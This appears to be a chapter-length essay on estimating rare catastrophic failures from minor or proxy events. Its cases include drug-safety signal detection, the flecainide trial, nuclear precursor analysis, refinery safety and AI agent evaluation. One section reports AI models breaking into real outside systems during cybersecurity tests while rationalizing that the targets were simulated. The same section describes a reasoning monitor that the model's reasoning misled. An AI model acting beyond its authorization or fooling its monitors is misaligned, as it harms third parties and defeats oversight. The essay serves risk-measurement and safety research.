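DuMouchel estimated the prior from the table itself. His model assumes that each count follows a Poisson distribution, which statisticians use for counts of independent events, with a mean equal to the true ratio times E. It also assumes that the true ratios come from a mixture of two gamma distributions, one mainly for ordinary pairs and one for pairs that people report unusually often. Five numbers describe the mixture, and the program picks the values that make the whole table of counts most probable. Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes, the term Katz used for Turing's formula.

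For the supplement reports, the program arrived at these values:

| Group | Share of pairs | Average true ratio | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5% | 1.06 | 2.03 | 1.91 |
| Over-reported | 6.5% | 8.14 | 3.25 | 0.40 |

### One report and sixteen reports

The program handles each cell in three steps.

1. It works out how likely the pair is to belong to each group, given its count.
2. It estimates the ratio separately for each group, by adding the observed count to α and the expected count to β.
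3. It takes a geometric average of the two estimates, weighted by the probabilities from the first step.

Below are the results for the vitamins and for Reumofan Plus, a supplement that 16 reports linked to weight gain.

| | Vitamins and cardiac function test | Reumofan Plus and weight gain |
|---|---|---|
| Observed count | 1 | 16 |
| Expected count | 0.0003 | 0.41 |
| Raw ratio | 3,356 | 39.4 |
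| Chance of being over-reported | 35% | over 99.99% |
| Estimate if ordinary | 1.3 | (has almost no weight) |
| Estimate if over-reported | 9.4 | 23.3 |
| Shrunken ratio | 2.63 | 23.26 |
| 90% interval | 0.52 to 16.02 | 15.68 to 33.48 |

For the pair with a single report, the estimate is more than 99.9% below the raw ratio. That report still raises the chance that the pair is over-reported from 6.5% to 35%, but the interval includes values well below 1, so there may be no association. For the pair with 16 reports, there is almost no doubt about which group it belongs to, but the estimate is still only about halfway between the raw ratio of 39.4 and the group's average of 8.1.

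Analysts often flag a drug and side-effect pair when the lower end of its interval is at least 2. In this dataset, 131 of 17,189 pairs meet this threshold, including Reumofan Plus with weight gain but not the vitamins.

### How well the flags work

The FDA routinely uses the method and credits it alone with first detecting fever-related seizures in young children given the 2010–11 Fluzone flu vaccine. Analysts also found unusual levels of liver damage among users of Hydroxycut, a weight-loss supplement. Medical records supported the link, and the product came off the market in May 2009.

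Success stories don't show how often the method misses a side effect. Harpaz, Odgers and colleagues (2014), including DuMouchel, tested it more systematically in *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions*. They collected 62 side effects that the FDA had added to drug labels in 2013 and 75 drug-effect pairs with no known link. They then calculated the shrunken ratios using only the reports received by various earlier dates.

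They scored the results by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen real side effect has a higher ratio than a randomly chosen unlinked pair. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The AUC was 0.81 with all the reports up to the autumn of 2013, 0.77 with reports up to the end of 2011, and 0.70 with reports up to the end of 2007. So the ratios gave some warning five years ahead, but not a very reliable one.

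The median ratio for the real side effects was 1.65, even with all the data. A cut-off of 2 would therefore have missed at least half of them. The test may also overstate the method's performance, because the FDA bases label changes partly on the same reports.

Scores were lower on other test sets. *Combining a Pharmacological Network Model with a Bayesian Signal Detection Algorithm* reports AUCs of 0.66 on 1,148 pairs and 0.60 on another 158, using FDA reports from 2004 to 2009.

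All these scores measure ranking, so, as with the programs that attached prepositional phrases, they are little evidence that the ratios themselves are right.

### Exchangeability

DuMouchel's method is an example of partial pooling. It treats each drug-effect pair as a group and pulls each group's estimate towards the average, more strongly when the group has less data.

Partial pooling requires exchangeability. Before seeing the data, the analyst must know of nothing that sets any group apart, so that swapping the groups' names would not change what the analyst expects. Some supplements may still be a hundred times more dangerous than others, as long as only the counts indicate which ones.

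Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes*, criticise much recent work in this field but present DuMouchel's method as a good example of how to borrow information. They argue that drugs and effects are genuinely exchangeable, so cells with many reports provide useful evidence about cells with few.

Exchangeability fails when the analyst knows something relevant. Tan and colleagues give the example of a drug taken by mouth and a reaction at the site of an injection. The count for that pair is zero because the combination is impossible, but partial pooling would still give it a ratio above zero. They advise checking for an excess of zeros before using DuMouchel's method, since neither of its two groups accounts for impossible pairs.

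One remedy is to pool only within groups whose members the analyst has no reason to tell apart, such as drugs of the same class. Another is to include known differences in the model. Polson and colleagues suggest adding drug class, type of effect and date.

Neither remedy helps with differences that nobody knows about. For more than 60 years, doctors used propylthiouracil and methimazole interchangeably to treat children with Graves' disease, which makes the thyroid overactive, so an analyst would have had good reason to treat the two drugs as exchangeable. But in reports on patients aged 17 or under, FDA scientists found strong signals of severe liver injury for propylthiouracil and not for methimazole. There were enough reports to reveal the difference, but with only one or two, partial pooling would have made propylthiouracil look nearly as safe as methimazole.

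The number of groups also matters. Empirical Bayes estimates the prior from the data and then treats it as known, so its intervals are too narrow when the prior is uncertain. Polson and colleagues say this made little difference in DuMouchel's applications, where thousands of cells allowed a precise estimate of the prior, but they warn that the errors can be large with few groups or sparse data. A fully hierarchical model instead puts a distribution on the prior's parameters and carries their uncertainty into the final estimate.

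### Pooling across failure categories in an AI test

Suppose a developer tests an agent for nine related kinds of failure, with 2,000 trials of each. The agent never leaks a password, but in the other eight categories it fails once per 2,000 trials on average. The developer wants to use those eight to estimate the rate of password leaks.

The usual prior for a failure rate is a beta distribution. Beta(a, b) works like a record of earlier trials with a failures and b successes, so its average is a/(a + b). After k failures in n new trials, the estimate is

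(a + k) / (a + b + n).

The three priors below all have an average of 5 in 10,000. They differ in the strength of pooling, which is the number of imaginary earlier trials, a + b.

| Prior | Imaginary trials | Estimate after 0 failures in 2,000 trials | Chance of 0 failures under this prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.05, 99.95) | 100 | 0.05/2,100 = 0.24 in 10,000 | 86% |
| Beta(0.5, 999.5) | 1,000 | 0.5/3,000 = 1.7 in 10,000 | 58% |
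| Beta(5, 9995) | 10,000 | 5/12,000 = 4.2 in 10,000 | 40% |

The highest estimate is about 17 times the lowest. If people used the agent 10 million times a day, the lowest estimate would mean about 240 leaked passwords a day and the highest about 4,200.

We can't tell from the password trials which prior is right, because a clean record is quite likely under all three, as the last column shows. All three estimates are also below the rule-of-three ceiling of 15 in 10,000.

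Evidence about how strongly to pool has to come from the spread of counts in the other categories. For example, eight categories could average one failure each in different ways. If their counts were 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2, the failure rates would seem similar across categories, which supports strong pooling. If the counts were 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 and 5, the rates would seem to vary a lot, which supports weaker pooling.

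For an average count of 1, the three priors imply between-category variances of about 21, 3 and 1.2. The uneven set has a variance of 3.1, close to the middle prior's. But eight counts are too few to measure a variance well (DuMouchel had over a million cells), and a single category with five failures accounts for most of the 3.1.

Even a perfect measurement of the spread would help only if password leaks were exchangeable with the other failures. They wouldn't be if the developer had trained the agent specifically to protect passwords, or if a leak took three mistakes in a row and the other failures took only one, because the developer would then have a reason to expect fewer leaks before seeing any data. The most worrying failures often differ from common ones in ways like these.

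### Hierarchical models in AI evaluation

AI evaluators have started to use hierarchical models, mostly to measure abilities. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) introduced *HiBayES*, one framework for doing this, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They point out that advanced tests often have a nested structure and are expensive to run on the most capable systems. For example, an agent might attempt each task several times, with the tasks divided among several fields. A hierarchical model can give each task its own difficulty while assuming that the difficulties within a field come from a common distribution. The estimate for a task with only a few attempts then also uses results from the other tasks.

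*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) compares hierarchical models with other methods on question-and-answer tests and an agent test. Methods that ignored the nesting gave biased estimates, which could make two AI models seem to differ when they did not. The main alternative was the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws whole groups of results to see how much the answer changes. It accounts for the nesting, but its estimates shifted substantially under different data conditions. On the agent test, the hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to those conditions.

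*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring failures. It uses tests of adversarial robustness, which measure how well a model withstands inputs designed to make it fail. Because similar prompts are not independent trials, the paper groups them by meaning and fits a hierarchical model to the groups. This reduced the average error by 4% to 73%.

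These results are good evidence that partial pooling helps when data are limited. They are weaker evidence about failures that occur once in a million uses, because an evaluator can check a pooled estimate of an ordinary success rate by running more trials, which is harder to do for failures this rare.

In AI 800-3, the US standards agency NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Deployment risk is closer to the second measure, and a hierarchical model can estimate it only if the test questions are reasonably representative of those people will ask.

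### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Partial pooling uses counts from related groups without changing those counts. Doctors have often gone further and treated patients to change a proxy, assuming the outcome would change too.

A heart attack can damage the heart's muscle and electrical system. Many survivors then have extra heartbeats, in which the lower left chamber contracts before it has had time to fill. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that doctors worried about these beats because they can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping. Suppressing them therefore seemed likely to prevent sudden deaths. Extra beats were also common enough to measure quickly. A doctor could count dozens in a day's recording, while a trial that counted deaths needed many patients and many months.

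Several drugs suppressed extra beats very well. The FDA approved one of them, flecainide, in 1985 for a more serious rhythm disorder. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, there was evidence by then that flecainide could cause dangerous rhythms, particularly in people with heart disease. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began in 1987 to test whether suppressing the extra beats saved lives.

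According to *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias*, patients could enter the trial if they had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, had a weakened heart and had at least six extra beats an hour. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient and kept only those in whom a drug improved the proxy by suppressing the extra beats. They then randomly assigned these patients to continue with a drug that had worked or to take a placebo.

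In 1989 an interim check found more deaths among patients taking flecainide or a similar drug, encainide, and the investigators stopped giving both. Their final count covered 1,498 patients, followed for ten months on average.

| | Flecainide or encainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
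| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs more than doubled the death rate. Most of the additional deaths were from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. The investigators continued testing a third drug, moricizine, but stopped that part of the trial too after more patients taking it died or had cardiac arrests.

A smaller trial of another drug, lorcainide, had a similar result. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that after six weeks, 2 of the 24 lorcainide patients who could still be measured had severe arrhythmias (8%), compared with 13 of 34 on placebo (38%). But 9 of the 48 patients who started on lorcainide had died, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo. The researchers concluded that lorcainide was effective against arrhythmia, and noted that they had not designed the study to measure survival. Their arrhythmia figures exclude everyone who had died, so they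 miss some of the patients the drug harmed most.

Doctors still disagree about how far the larger trial's result extends. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that guidelines applied it too widely, to related drugs and other kinds of heart disease, without relevant data. Most of the trial's patients joined soon after a heart attack, and few had received the procedures that now commonly restore blood flow to the heart. Using their death rate to judge the risk for other patients also borrows from a different configuration.

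### Acting on a proxy

The extra beats may have been a good warning sign. Suppose that 1,000 heart attack survivors have heavy scarring and another 1,000 have light scarring. Suppose also that scarring causes both extra beats and deaths, but the extra beats themselves are harmless.

| Scarring | Patients | Frequent extra beats | Deaths in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 1,000 | 80% | 10% |
| Light | 1,000 | 20% | 2% |

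Of the 1,000 patients with frequent extra beats, 800 have heavy scarring and 200 have light scarring, so 84 of them die. Of the 1,000 without frequent extra beats, 36 die. Patients with frequent extra beats are more than twice as likely to die, so a doctor would be right to count extra beats when deciding whom to watch most closely.

Suppose a drug stops all the extra beats. Because the scars remain, 120 of the 2,000 patients still die. A doctor who extrapolates from the untreated patients would expect a death rate of only 3.6%, or 72 deaths. If the drug also triggers fatal rhythms in 3% of patients, the actual number of deaths rises to about 180.

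The doctor's estimate depended on the death rate among patients with few extra beats. That rate was correct for people who naturally had few, most of whom had light scarring, but wrong for people whose extra beats a drug had stopped. A proxy can predict an outcome well until someone acts on it, because the action can change the proxy without changing whatever linked it to the outcome. The action can also create a new way of failing that is unrelated to the proxy. AI developers act on a proxy when they train a model to avoid its common failures.

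### Validating a proxy across many trials

Medical researchers use the term "surrogate" for a proxy that replaces the real outcome in a trial. Their standard response to this problem is to keep using surrogates, but only after validating them across many trials.

Patients with more extra beats die more often, but researchers also need to know whether treatments that reduce extra beats reduce deaths. To find out, they plot a collection of randomised trials on a graph, with one point per trial showing the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome. If the treatments that improved the surrogate most also saved the most lives, researchers can fit a line through the points and use it to predict a new treatment's effect on the outcome from its effect on the surrogate. The points for flecainide, encainide and lorcainide would show large improvements in heart rhythm but more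 deaths.

Blood pressure has been a much more reliable proxy. Across many trials, covering drugs that work in different ways, larger reductions in blood pressure have gone with larger reductions in strokes. The variety of drugs matters because a line fitted to one type may not hold for a drug that works differently and has different side effects.

Developers could validate a proxy for AI failures in the same way, by applying a range of safety interventions to a range of models and checking whether the interventions that most reduced small failures also most reduced serious ones. But each comparison requires measuring the serious failures directly, with and without the intervention, which is very hard if they are rare enough to need a proxy.

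## Nuclear and refinery accidents: what minor events say about disasters

Nuclear regulators cannot validate a proxy across many trials, because there have been almost no accidents to test it against. American power reactors ran for 432 reactor-years (years of service summed across reactors) between 1969 and 1979. Only one accident in that time, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, severely damaged a reactor core. Operators had also reported thousands of smaller malfunctions, and that summer the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a programme to work out how close each one had come to causing an accident.

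The NRC calls these malfunctions accident sequence precursors, meaning events that could be one step in a chain leading to core damage. Precursors are the proxy events, and core damage is the target event. The method is a form of scaling, but each precursor gets its own link factor, the conditional core damage probability. This is the chance that the event would have ended in core damage, given what had already gone wrong. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* generally counts an event as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

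### Event trees

Engineers calculate the conditional probability with an event tree. The tree starts from a malfunction and splits at each safeguard into a branch where the safeguard works and a branch where it fails. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of reaching its end. According to *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004), the first trees covered four starting points: loss of the water supply that carries heat away from the reactor, loss of outside electrical power, a small coolant leak and a broken steam line.

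Suppose a plant loses outside power. In this invented example, its diesel generators fail to start 1 time in 100. If they fail, a steam-driven pump also fails 1 time in 20, and the operators then fail to restore power in time 1 time in 5. The chance of core damage after a power loss is

1/100 × 1/20 × 1/5 = 1/10,000.

If the diesels did fail that day, the engineer replaces the 1/100 with 1, and the chance rises to 1 in 100. Engineers also assess periods when equipment was broken but nothing else went wrong. Say the diesels were out of order for 73 days, a fifth of a year, and the plant loses outside power once every ten years on average. The expected number of power losses in that period is 0.02, so the chance of core damage is 0.02 × 1/20 × 1/5, or 2 in 10,000.

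To get a rate, the engineer adds up the probabilities and divides by the reactor-years. Suppose plants lose outside power 100 times in 1,000 reactor-years, and the diesels start 99 times and fail once. The sum is 99 × 0.0001 + 0.01, or about 0.02 accidents, so the rate is 2 per 100,000 reactor-years.

That answer is twice as high as it should be. If each power loss has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing core damage, 100 of them should cause 0.01 accidents. The engineer overcounts by treating the diesels that failed as certain failures, while treating those that started as though they might have failed. Adding the periods when the diesels were broken but the power stayed on would count the same danger yet again. Minogue (1983), in *Interim Research Information Letter 136*, an NRC memo on the programme's first results, notes that the original analysts thought overcounting might have inflated their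 estimate by up to a factor of three. Another NRC office thought the factor could be considerably higher.

An event tree is useful because engineers can fill it in without observing a damaged core. They can count the far more common failures of diesels and pumps, or estimate the later steps by computer simulation. But even these counts can be small. The failure rate for the backup pumps that supply cooling water came from only eight events. The analysts used their judgement to give each failure a weight of 0.1, 0.5 or 1, to allow for operators fixing it in time. Minogue warned that estimates further along the tree depend more on extrapolation and less on observation. Core damage is at the end, so its frequency was the least reliable number the programme produced.

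### The 1982 estimate and the industry's objection

Minarick and Kukielka (1982) published the first results in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*. They screened about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979, studied 529 in detail and kept 169 as precursors. They estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, much higher than the rates from most engineers' models of the plants.

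The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, assembled a team to check the work and concluded that the estimate was 30 times too high. The team argued that the event trees left out equipment that could have stopped an accident and understated operators' ability to improvise. It also thought some of the failures were irrelevant, and it accounted for improvements that plants had made since Three Mile Island.

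Minogue replied that INPO seemed to have reached the factor of 30 by leaving out Three Mile Island and comparing what remained. When the NRC calculated the overall rate the same way from both sets of figures, the results differed by a factor of four to seven.

| | NRC's contractors | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Fire at Browns Ferry, 1975 | 0.39 | 0.0036 |
| Instrument failure at Rancho Seco, 1978 | 0.25 | 0.00036 |
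| Core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, all events | 4.5 | 0.76 |

The first three rows show the number of accidents each event adds to the sum. The contractors counted Three Mile Island as 1 because the core damage happened. INPO reduced this to 0.27 by spreading the accident over about 1,500 reactor-years of experience in several countries, though it did not look for more precursors in the additional years.

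The contractors' and INPO's estimates differed by a factor of more than 100 for the Browns Ferry fire and almost 700 for Rancho Seco, although both teams had experienced engineers and detailed records of the events. An NRC advisory committee expected large differences to remain even if the teams used identical event trees, because so much depended on judgement. The overall rates are closer mainly because Three Mile Island contributes more than half of the contractors' total and most of INPO's.

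So the 1982 estimate also depended much less on minor events than the total of 19,400 reports might suggest. At 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years, the expected number of accidents in 432 reactor-years is about 1.9, and the three events in the table account for 1.64 of that. Dividing one accident by 432 reactor-years gives 2.3 per 1,000, well within Minarick and Kukielka's range.

A fairer test of the method is to leave out Three Mile Island and see how many accidents the other events imply. The contractors' figures imply about 0.9 and INPO's about 0.06. One accident happened, which fits the contractors' figure better, since INPO's rate would produce an accident in such a period only about 6% of the time. But this is weak evidence, because both teams knew about Three Mile Island when they made their judgements, and INPO's figures partly describe plants as they were after the repairs.

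William Cottrell, who directed the centre that produced the estimate, wrote in the preface to Minarick and Kukielka's report that the estimate could be too low by a factor of two or three, or too high by a factor of ten or a hundred.

### The accidents that followed

Sattison gives the programme's next estimate, for 1980 and 1981, as 1.6 cases of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years, down from 23 for the earlier period. Sattison attributes the fall to more reliable equipment and additional protection, but part of it reflects the absence of another accident like Three Mile Island. Without the three worst events, the contractors' higher figure drops to about 7 per 10,000, and the fall is closer to a factor of four than fourteen.

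No American power reactor has had a core-damage accident since 1979. Roughly a hundred reactors were in service for most of that time, for a total of more than 4,000 reactor-years. At even the low end of the 1982 range, 1.7 per 1,000 reactor-years, about seven accidents would be expected. At the 1980–81 rate, the expected number is about 0.6, and the chance of none is a little over 50%.

The clean record therefore fits the later estimate and rules out the earlier one as a forecast. It doesn't show that INPO was right about the 1970s, because the plants changed after Three Mile Island, and Minarick and Kukielka had said they expected those changes to reduce the risk considerably. It also doesn't confirm the later estimate, because a rate ten times lower would have produced the same record.

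In the mid-1980s, the programme stopped publishing an average rate of core damage and began listing how many precursors fell into each severity band. Sattison warns against reading long-term trends in risk from these lists, because the rules for choosing events and the models for assessing them kept changing.

The number of precursors is also a poor guide to the total risk. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, the lowest ten-year total since the programme began. Two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the combined risk.

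### Common-cause failure

Event trees can badly understate risk if one cause defeats several safeguards. Engineers call this common-cause failure.

Suppose a plant has three backup pumps, each of which fails to start 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 1 time in a million. Now suppose that one in ten of each pump's failures has a cause that affects all three, such as a mechanic fitting the same wrong part to each. All three then fail together about 1 time in 1,000. Each pump still fails 1 time in 100, but multiplying the three rates gives an answer about 1,000 times too low.

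Adding a fourth pump of the same design would barely help. The chance of all the pumps failing independently would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the shared cause would still disable them all 1 time in 1,000.

Safety equipment has failed together at real nuclear plants. During a 1974 test at Turkey Point in Florida, all three of a reactor's backup feedwater pumps failed to start. In 1975, a cable fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama disabled equipment in several safety systems at once.

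Precursor analysis accounts for part of the risk from failures that share a cause. When three pumps fail together, the engineer enters all three as failed and doesn't need to know how likely that was. An analyst who models a plant purely from the failure rates of its parts has to anticipate the shared cause. Minogue believed that common-cause failures and subtle interactions between systems explained much of the gap between the precursor estimates and those from such models, which at the time averaged about 3 cases of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years. But precursors reveal only the combinations of failures that have already occurred, and the engineer still multiplies failure probabilities for the safeguards that the event did not test.

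### Heinrich's triangle

Factory safety managers have long used a much simpler way to estimate major events from minor ones. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed that for every accident causing a major injury there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. People usually draw these ratios as a triangle, with the major injury at the top.

If the ratio of minor to major injuries is fixed, a manager can estimate major injuries without an event tree. A manager who records 58 minor injuries should expect two major ones, and halving the minor injuries should halve the major ones. In the precursor programme, by contrast, one event can count thousands of times as much as another.

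There is some evidence for the triangle. In 1969 Frank Bird studied about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies and, like Heinrich, found many more minor injuries than serious ones, though his ratio of 10 to 1 was about a third of Heinrich's. In 2018 Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore found that, among more than 25,000 American mining establishments, those with more minor injuries were more likely to have a death. This supports using minor injuries as a warning sign, even if the ratio isn't the same everywhere.

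The nuclear record doesn't form a neat triangle either. In Sattison's figures for 1984, 16 precursors had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage, but only 8 fell in the next band down. In 1985 the numbers were 8 and 14. Operators don't have to report every small fault, which may explain why the lower band has so few. But the number of worse precursors halved between the two years while the number of milder ones rose, so anyone who used the milder ones to predict the worse ones would have expected an increase.

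Suppose a company has one death for every 1,000 minor injuries from slips, and one for every 20 from falls off ladders and scaffolding. Its overall ratio of deaths to minor injuries can shift if the mix of slips and falls changes, even if neither hazard becomes more or less deadly.

| | Minor injuries from slips | Minor injuries from falls | All minor injuries | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
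| Before new flooring | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| After new flooring | 500 | 100 | 600 | 0.5 + 5 = 5.5 |

Suppose new flooring halves the number of slips, and minor injuries fall by 45%. A manager who assumes a fixed ratio of minor injuries to deaths would expect deaths to fall from 6 to about 3.3, but they fall only to 5.5. The most common minor injuries are the easiest to reduce, and they may not share a cause with the deaths. The ratio is even less likely to stay constant in deliberate attacks, because attackers choose what to attempt.

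### The Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped, and its vapour exploded. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

At the board's urging, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its five American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually known as the Baker Panel, distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety covers the slips, falls and cuts that injure one worker at a time, while process safety means keeping dangerous materials inside the equipment.

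BP had substantially reduced its personal injury rates before the explosion. CBS News reported the panel's conclusion that the company had mistaken the reduction for evidence that its process safety was acceptable. A summary by the US Department of Energy (2007) calls the result "a false sense of confidence".

The injury rates accurately measured how often workers got hurt in everyday accidents, and that rate had fallen. But wearing gloves and holding the handrail don't prevent a tower from being overfilled. In the terms used earlier, the proxy had very low coverage, because few of the ways a refinery can explode first show up as minor injuries.

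A better proxy would be an event on the path to an explosion, such as a leak, an overfilled tower or a failed alarm test. The Chemical Safety Board called on BP to improve its incident reporting and adopt new indicators of safety. A developer faces the same problem when using counts of a chatbot's rude or inaccurate answers to estimate the risk that an agent will break into other people's computers.

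### When AI models entered real systems

Such break-ins have already happened. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic had asked the models to break into fictional targets and told them they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake left them connected. It later found a fourth incident. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September, Anthropic concluded that the models explained away signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal their actions and no goal beyond the assigned task.

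Each incident resembles a malfunction at a nuclear plant while several safeguards were out of service. The test environment wasn't sealed off, and Anthropic had left out the filters it normally ships with its products because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. To treat the incidents as precursors, an analyst would need the probability that each would have led to something much worse, such as a hospital losing its computers for several days.

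Even the rate of these incidents depends heavily on the denominator. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model might have reached the internet, and found that six had led to a break-in, or about 4 in 100,000. It then searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found only one more such run beyond those it knew about when it first went public, for a total of seven, or about 1.5 in 100 million. The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower, largely because most of those transcripts came from work in which a break-in was never likely. The seven runs also weren't independent, since all used tests built by the same outside company and four broke into the same organisation.

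An event tree for these incidents might have four branches.

| Safeguard | What is known | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The model realises that the target is real and stops | One model did, but usually carried on when Anthropic replayed earlier points in the run | How often models stop in ordinary use |
| An automatic check blocks the model | The filters in Anthropic's products would have blocked the three incidents it tested | How often they would miss a different kind of attack |
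| The victim notices in time | Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July had noticed | How often other victims would |
| The system is not a critical one | None of the incidents caused a disaster | How often a model would reach a critical system |

Anthropic has tried to measure the first branch by simulation. In an exercise that could not be solved within the rules, Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models did so in 31% and 33% of runs. An analyst can't put these percentages directly into the tree, because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and Anthropic doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in real use. The models that behaved harmfully also said they thought part of the situation was fake, which it was.

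The first two branches also have a common cause. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions, and it flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident. The model had continued because it mistakenly reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, and the same reasoning misled the monitor. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50%.

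Suppose a model that reaches a real system carries on 30% of the time, and a monitor misses 10% of break-ins in ordinary tests. Multiplying gives a 3% chance that a break-in goes ahead unnoticed. But if the monitor misses 60% of the cases in which the model has rationalized carrying on, the real chance is 18%, six times as high.

No one has comparable numbers for the last two branches. The four incidents together would count as 0.4 of a disaster if each had a 1 in 10 chance of leading to one, but only 0.0004 if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance. Nuclear engineers' estimates differed by a factor of more than 100 for a fire they had studied in detail, at a type of plant they had been modelling for years, so a factor of 1,000 would not be surprising here.

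The NRC also had much better records. Sattison points out that American law requires plants to report safety failures, that the NRC keeps inspectors at every plant, and that the penalties for hiding a failure are severe. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own transcripts after OpenAI disclosed a similar one, and its first search missed the fourth incident. It has since given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to investigate.

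Sattison adds that a precursor programme needs risk models good enough to give confidence that analysts have identified the main ways an accident could happen. AI developers don't have such models yet. Anthropic says it had never tested its models on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within the rules. A tree based only on these four incidents would start with an environment that was thought to be sealed but was open. Analysts would need a separate tree for another incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

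Regulators could also use the precursor programme's list of the most serious events to decide what to fix, which depends less on exact probabilities. Minogue considered this list, about fifty events out of 19,400, the programme's most reliable result, even though reviewers disputed the probabilities attached to the events. Anthropic can also decide what to fix without knowing the chance of a disaster. It has tightened the isolation of its test environments and is working on monitors that are harder for a model's reasoning to mislead.

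## Simulated robots and cars: learning from weaker agents

AI developers have a source of failure data that nuclear engineers lack. An agent that learns by trial and error fails often early in training, and its developer can record every failure. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used such records to help measure how often a finished agent fails. Their paper introduced to AI evaluation the idea of learning about a strong system's rare failures from weaker versions of it.

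Uesato and colleagues tested a simulated car and the humanoid described earlier, which fell about once in 110,000 attempts after training. Each run, or episode, begins in a random situation, such as a particular pose for the humanoid. A program that predicts which poses lead to falls might need a thousand falls to learn from, and the finished humanoid would take about 110 million episodes to produce them. Earlier versions fell far more often, so the researchers trained the predictor on those. The proxy event is a fall by a weaker agent, and the target event is a fall by the finished one.

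### What weak and strong agents share

Records from weaker agents help if the same situations are dangerous for every version. In its simplest form, the assumption is that the chance of failure is a product of two factors:

P(failure) = g(situation) × h(agent).

Here g is how dangerous a situation is compared with others, and h is how prone the agent is to failing in general. The invented numbers below fit this pattern exactly.

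| Starting pose | Share of starts | Early agent falls | Middle agent falls | Finished agent falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awkward | 1% | 1 in 2 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Ordinary | 99% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| All poses | 100% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Awkward poses are 10,000 times as dangerous as ordinary ones for all three agents. A tester could learn this ratio, which g describes, from the early agent, because it falls often.

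The tester can't learn the finished agent's h in the same way, because each agent has its own. In the table, h drops by a factor of 10 between the first two agents and by a factor of 50 between the last two, so someone extrapolating from the first two would have guessed wrong. Extending a trend is risky with real agents too, since Uesato and colleagues found that robustness did not rise steadily over training.

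Their method needs only g. If a predictor overstates every failure probability by a factor of 500, the ratios between situations stay the same, so the method still chooses the same situations to test. Counting the finished agent's own falls then gives the overall failure rate.

### From predictions to a failure rate

This is guided sampling with the importance-sampling correction described earlier. The predictor's output becomes a score s for each situation, greater than 0 and at most 1. More dangerous situations get higher scores.

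1. Draw a situation at random, just as in ordinary use.
2. Keep it with probability s. Otherwise, discard it without running the agent.
3. Run the finished agent in each situation kept, and record c = 1 if it fails and c = 0 if it doesn't.
4. Weight each result by (average score in ordinary use) / s, to undo the skewed selection.

After n episodes, the estimate is

(average score / n) × the sum of c/s.

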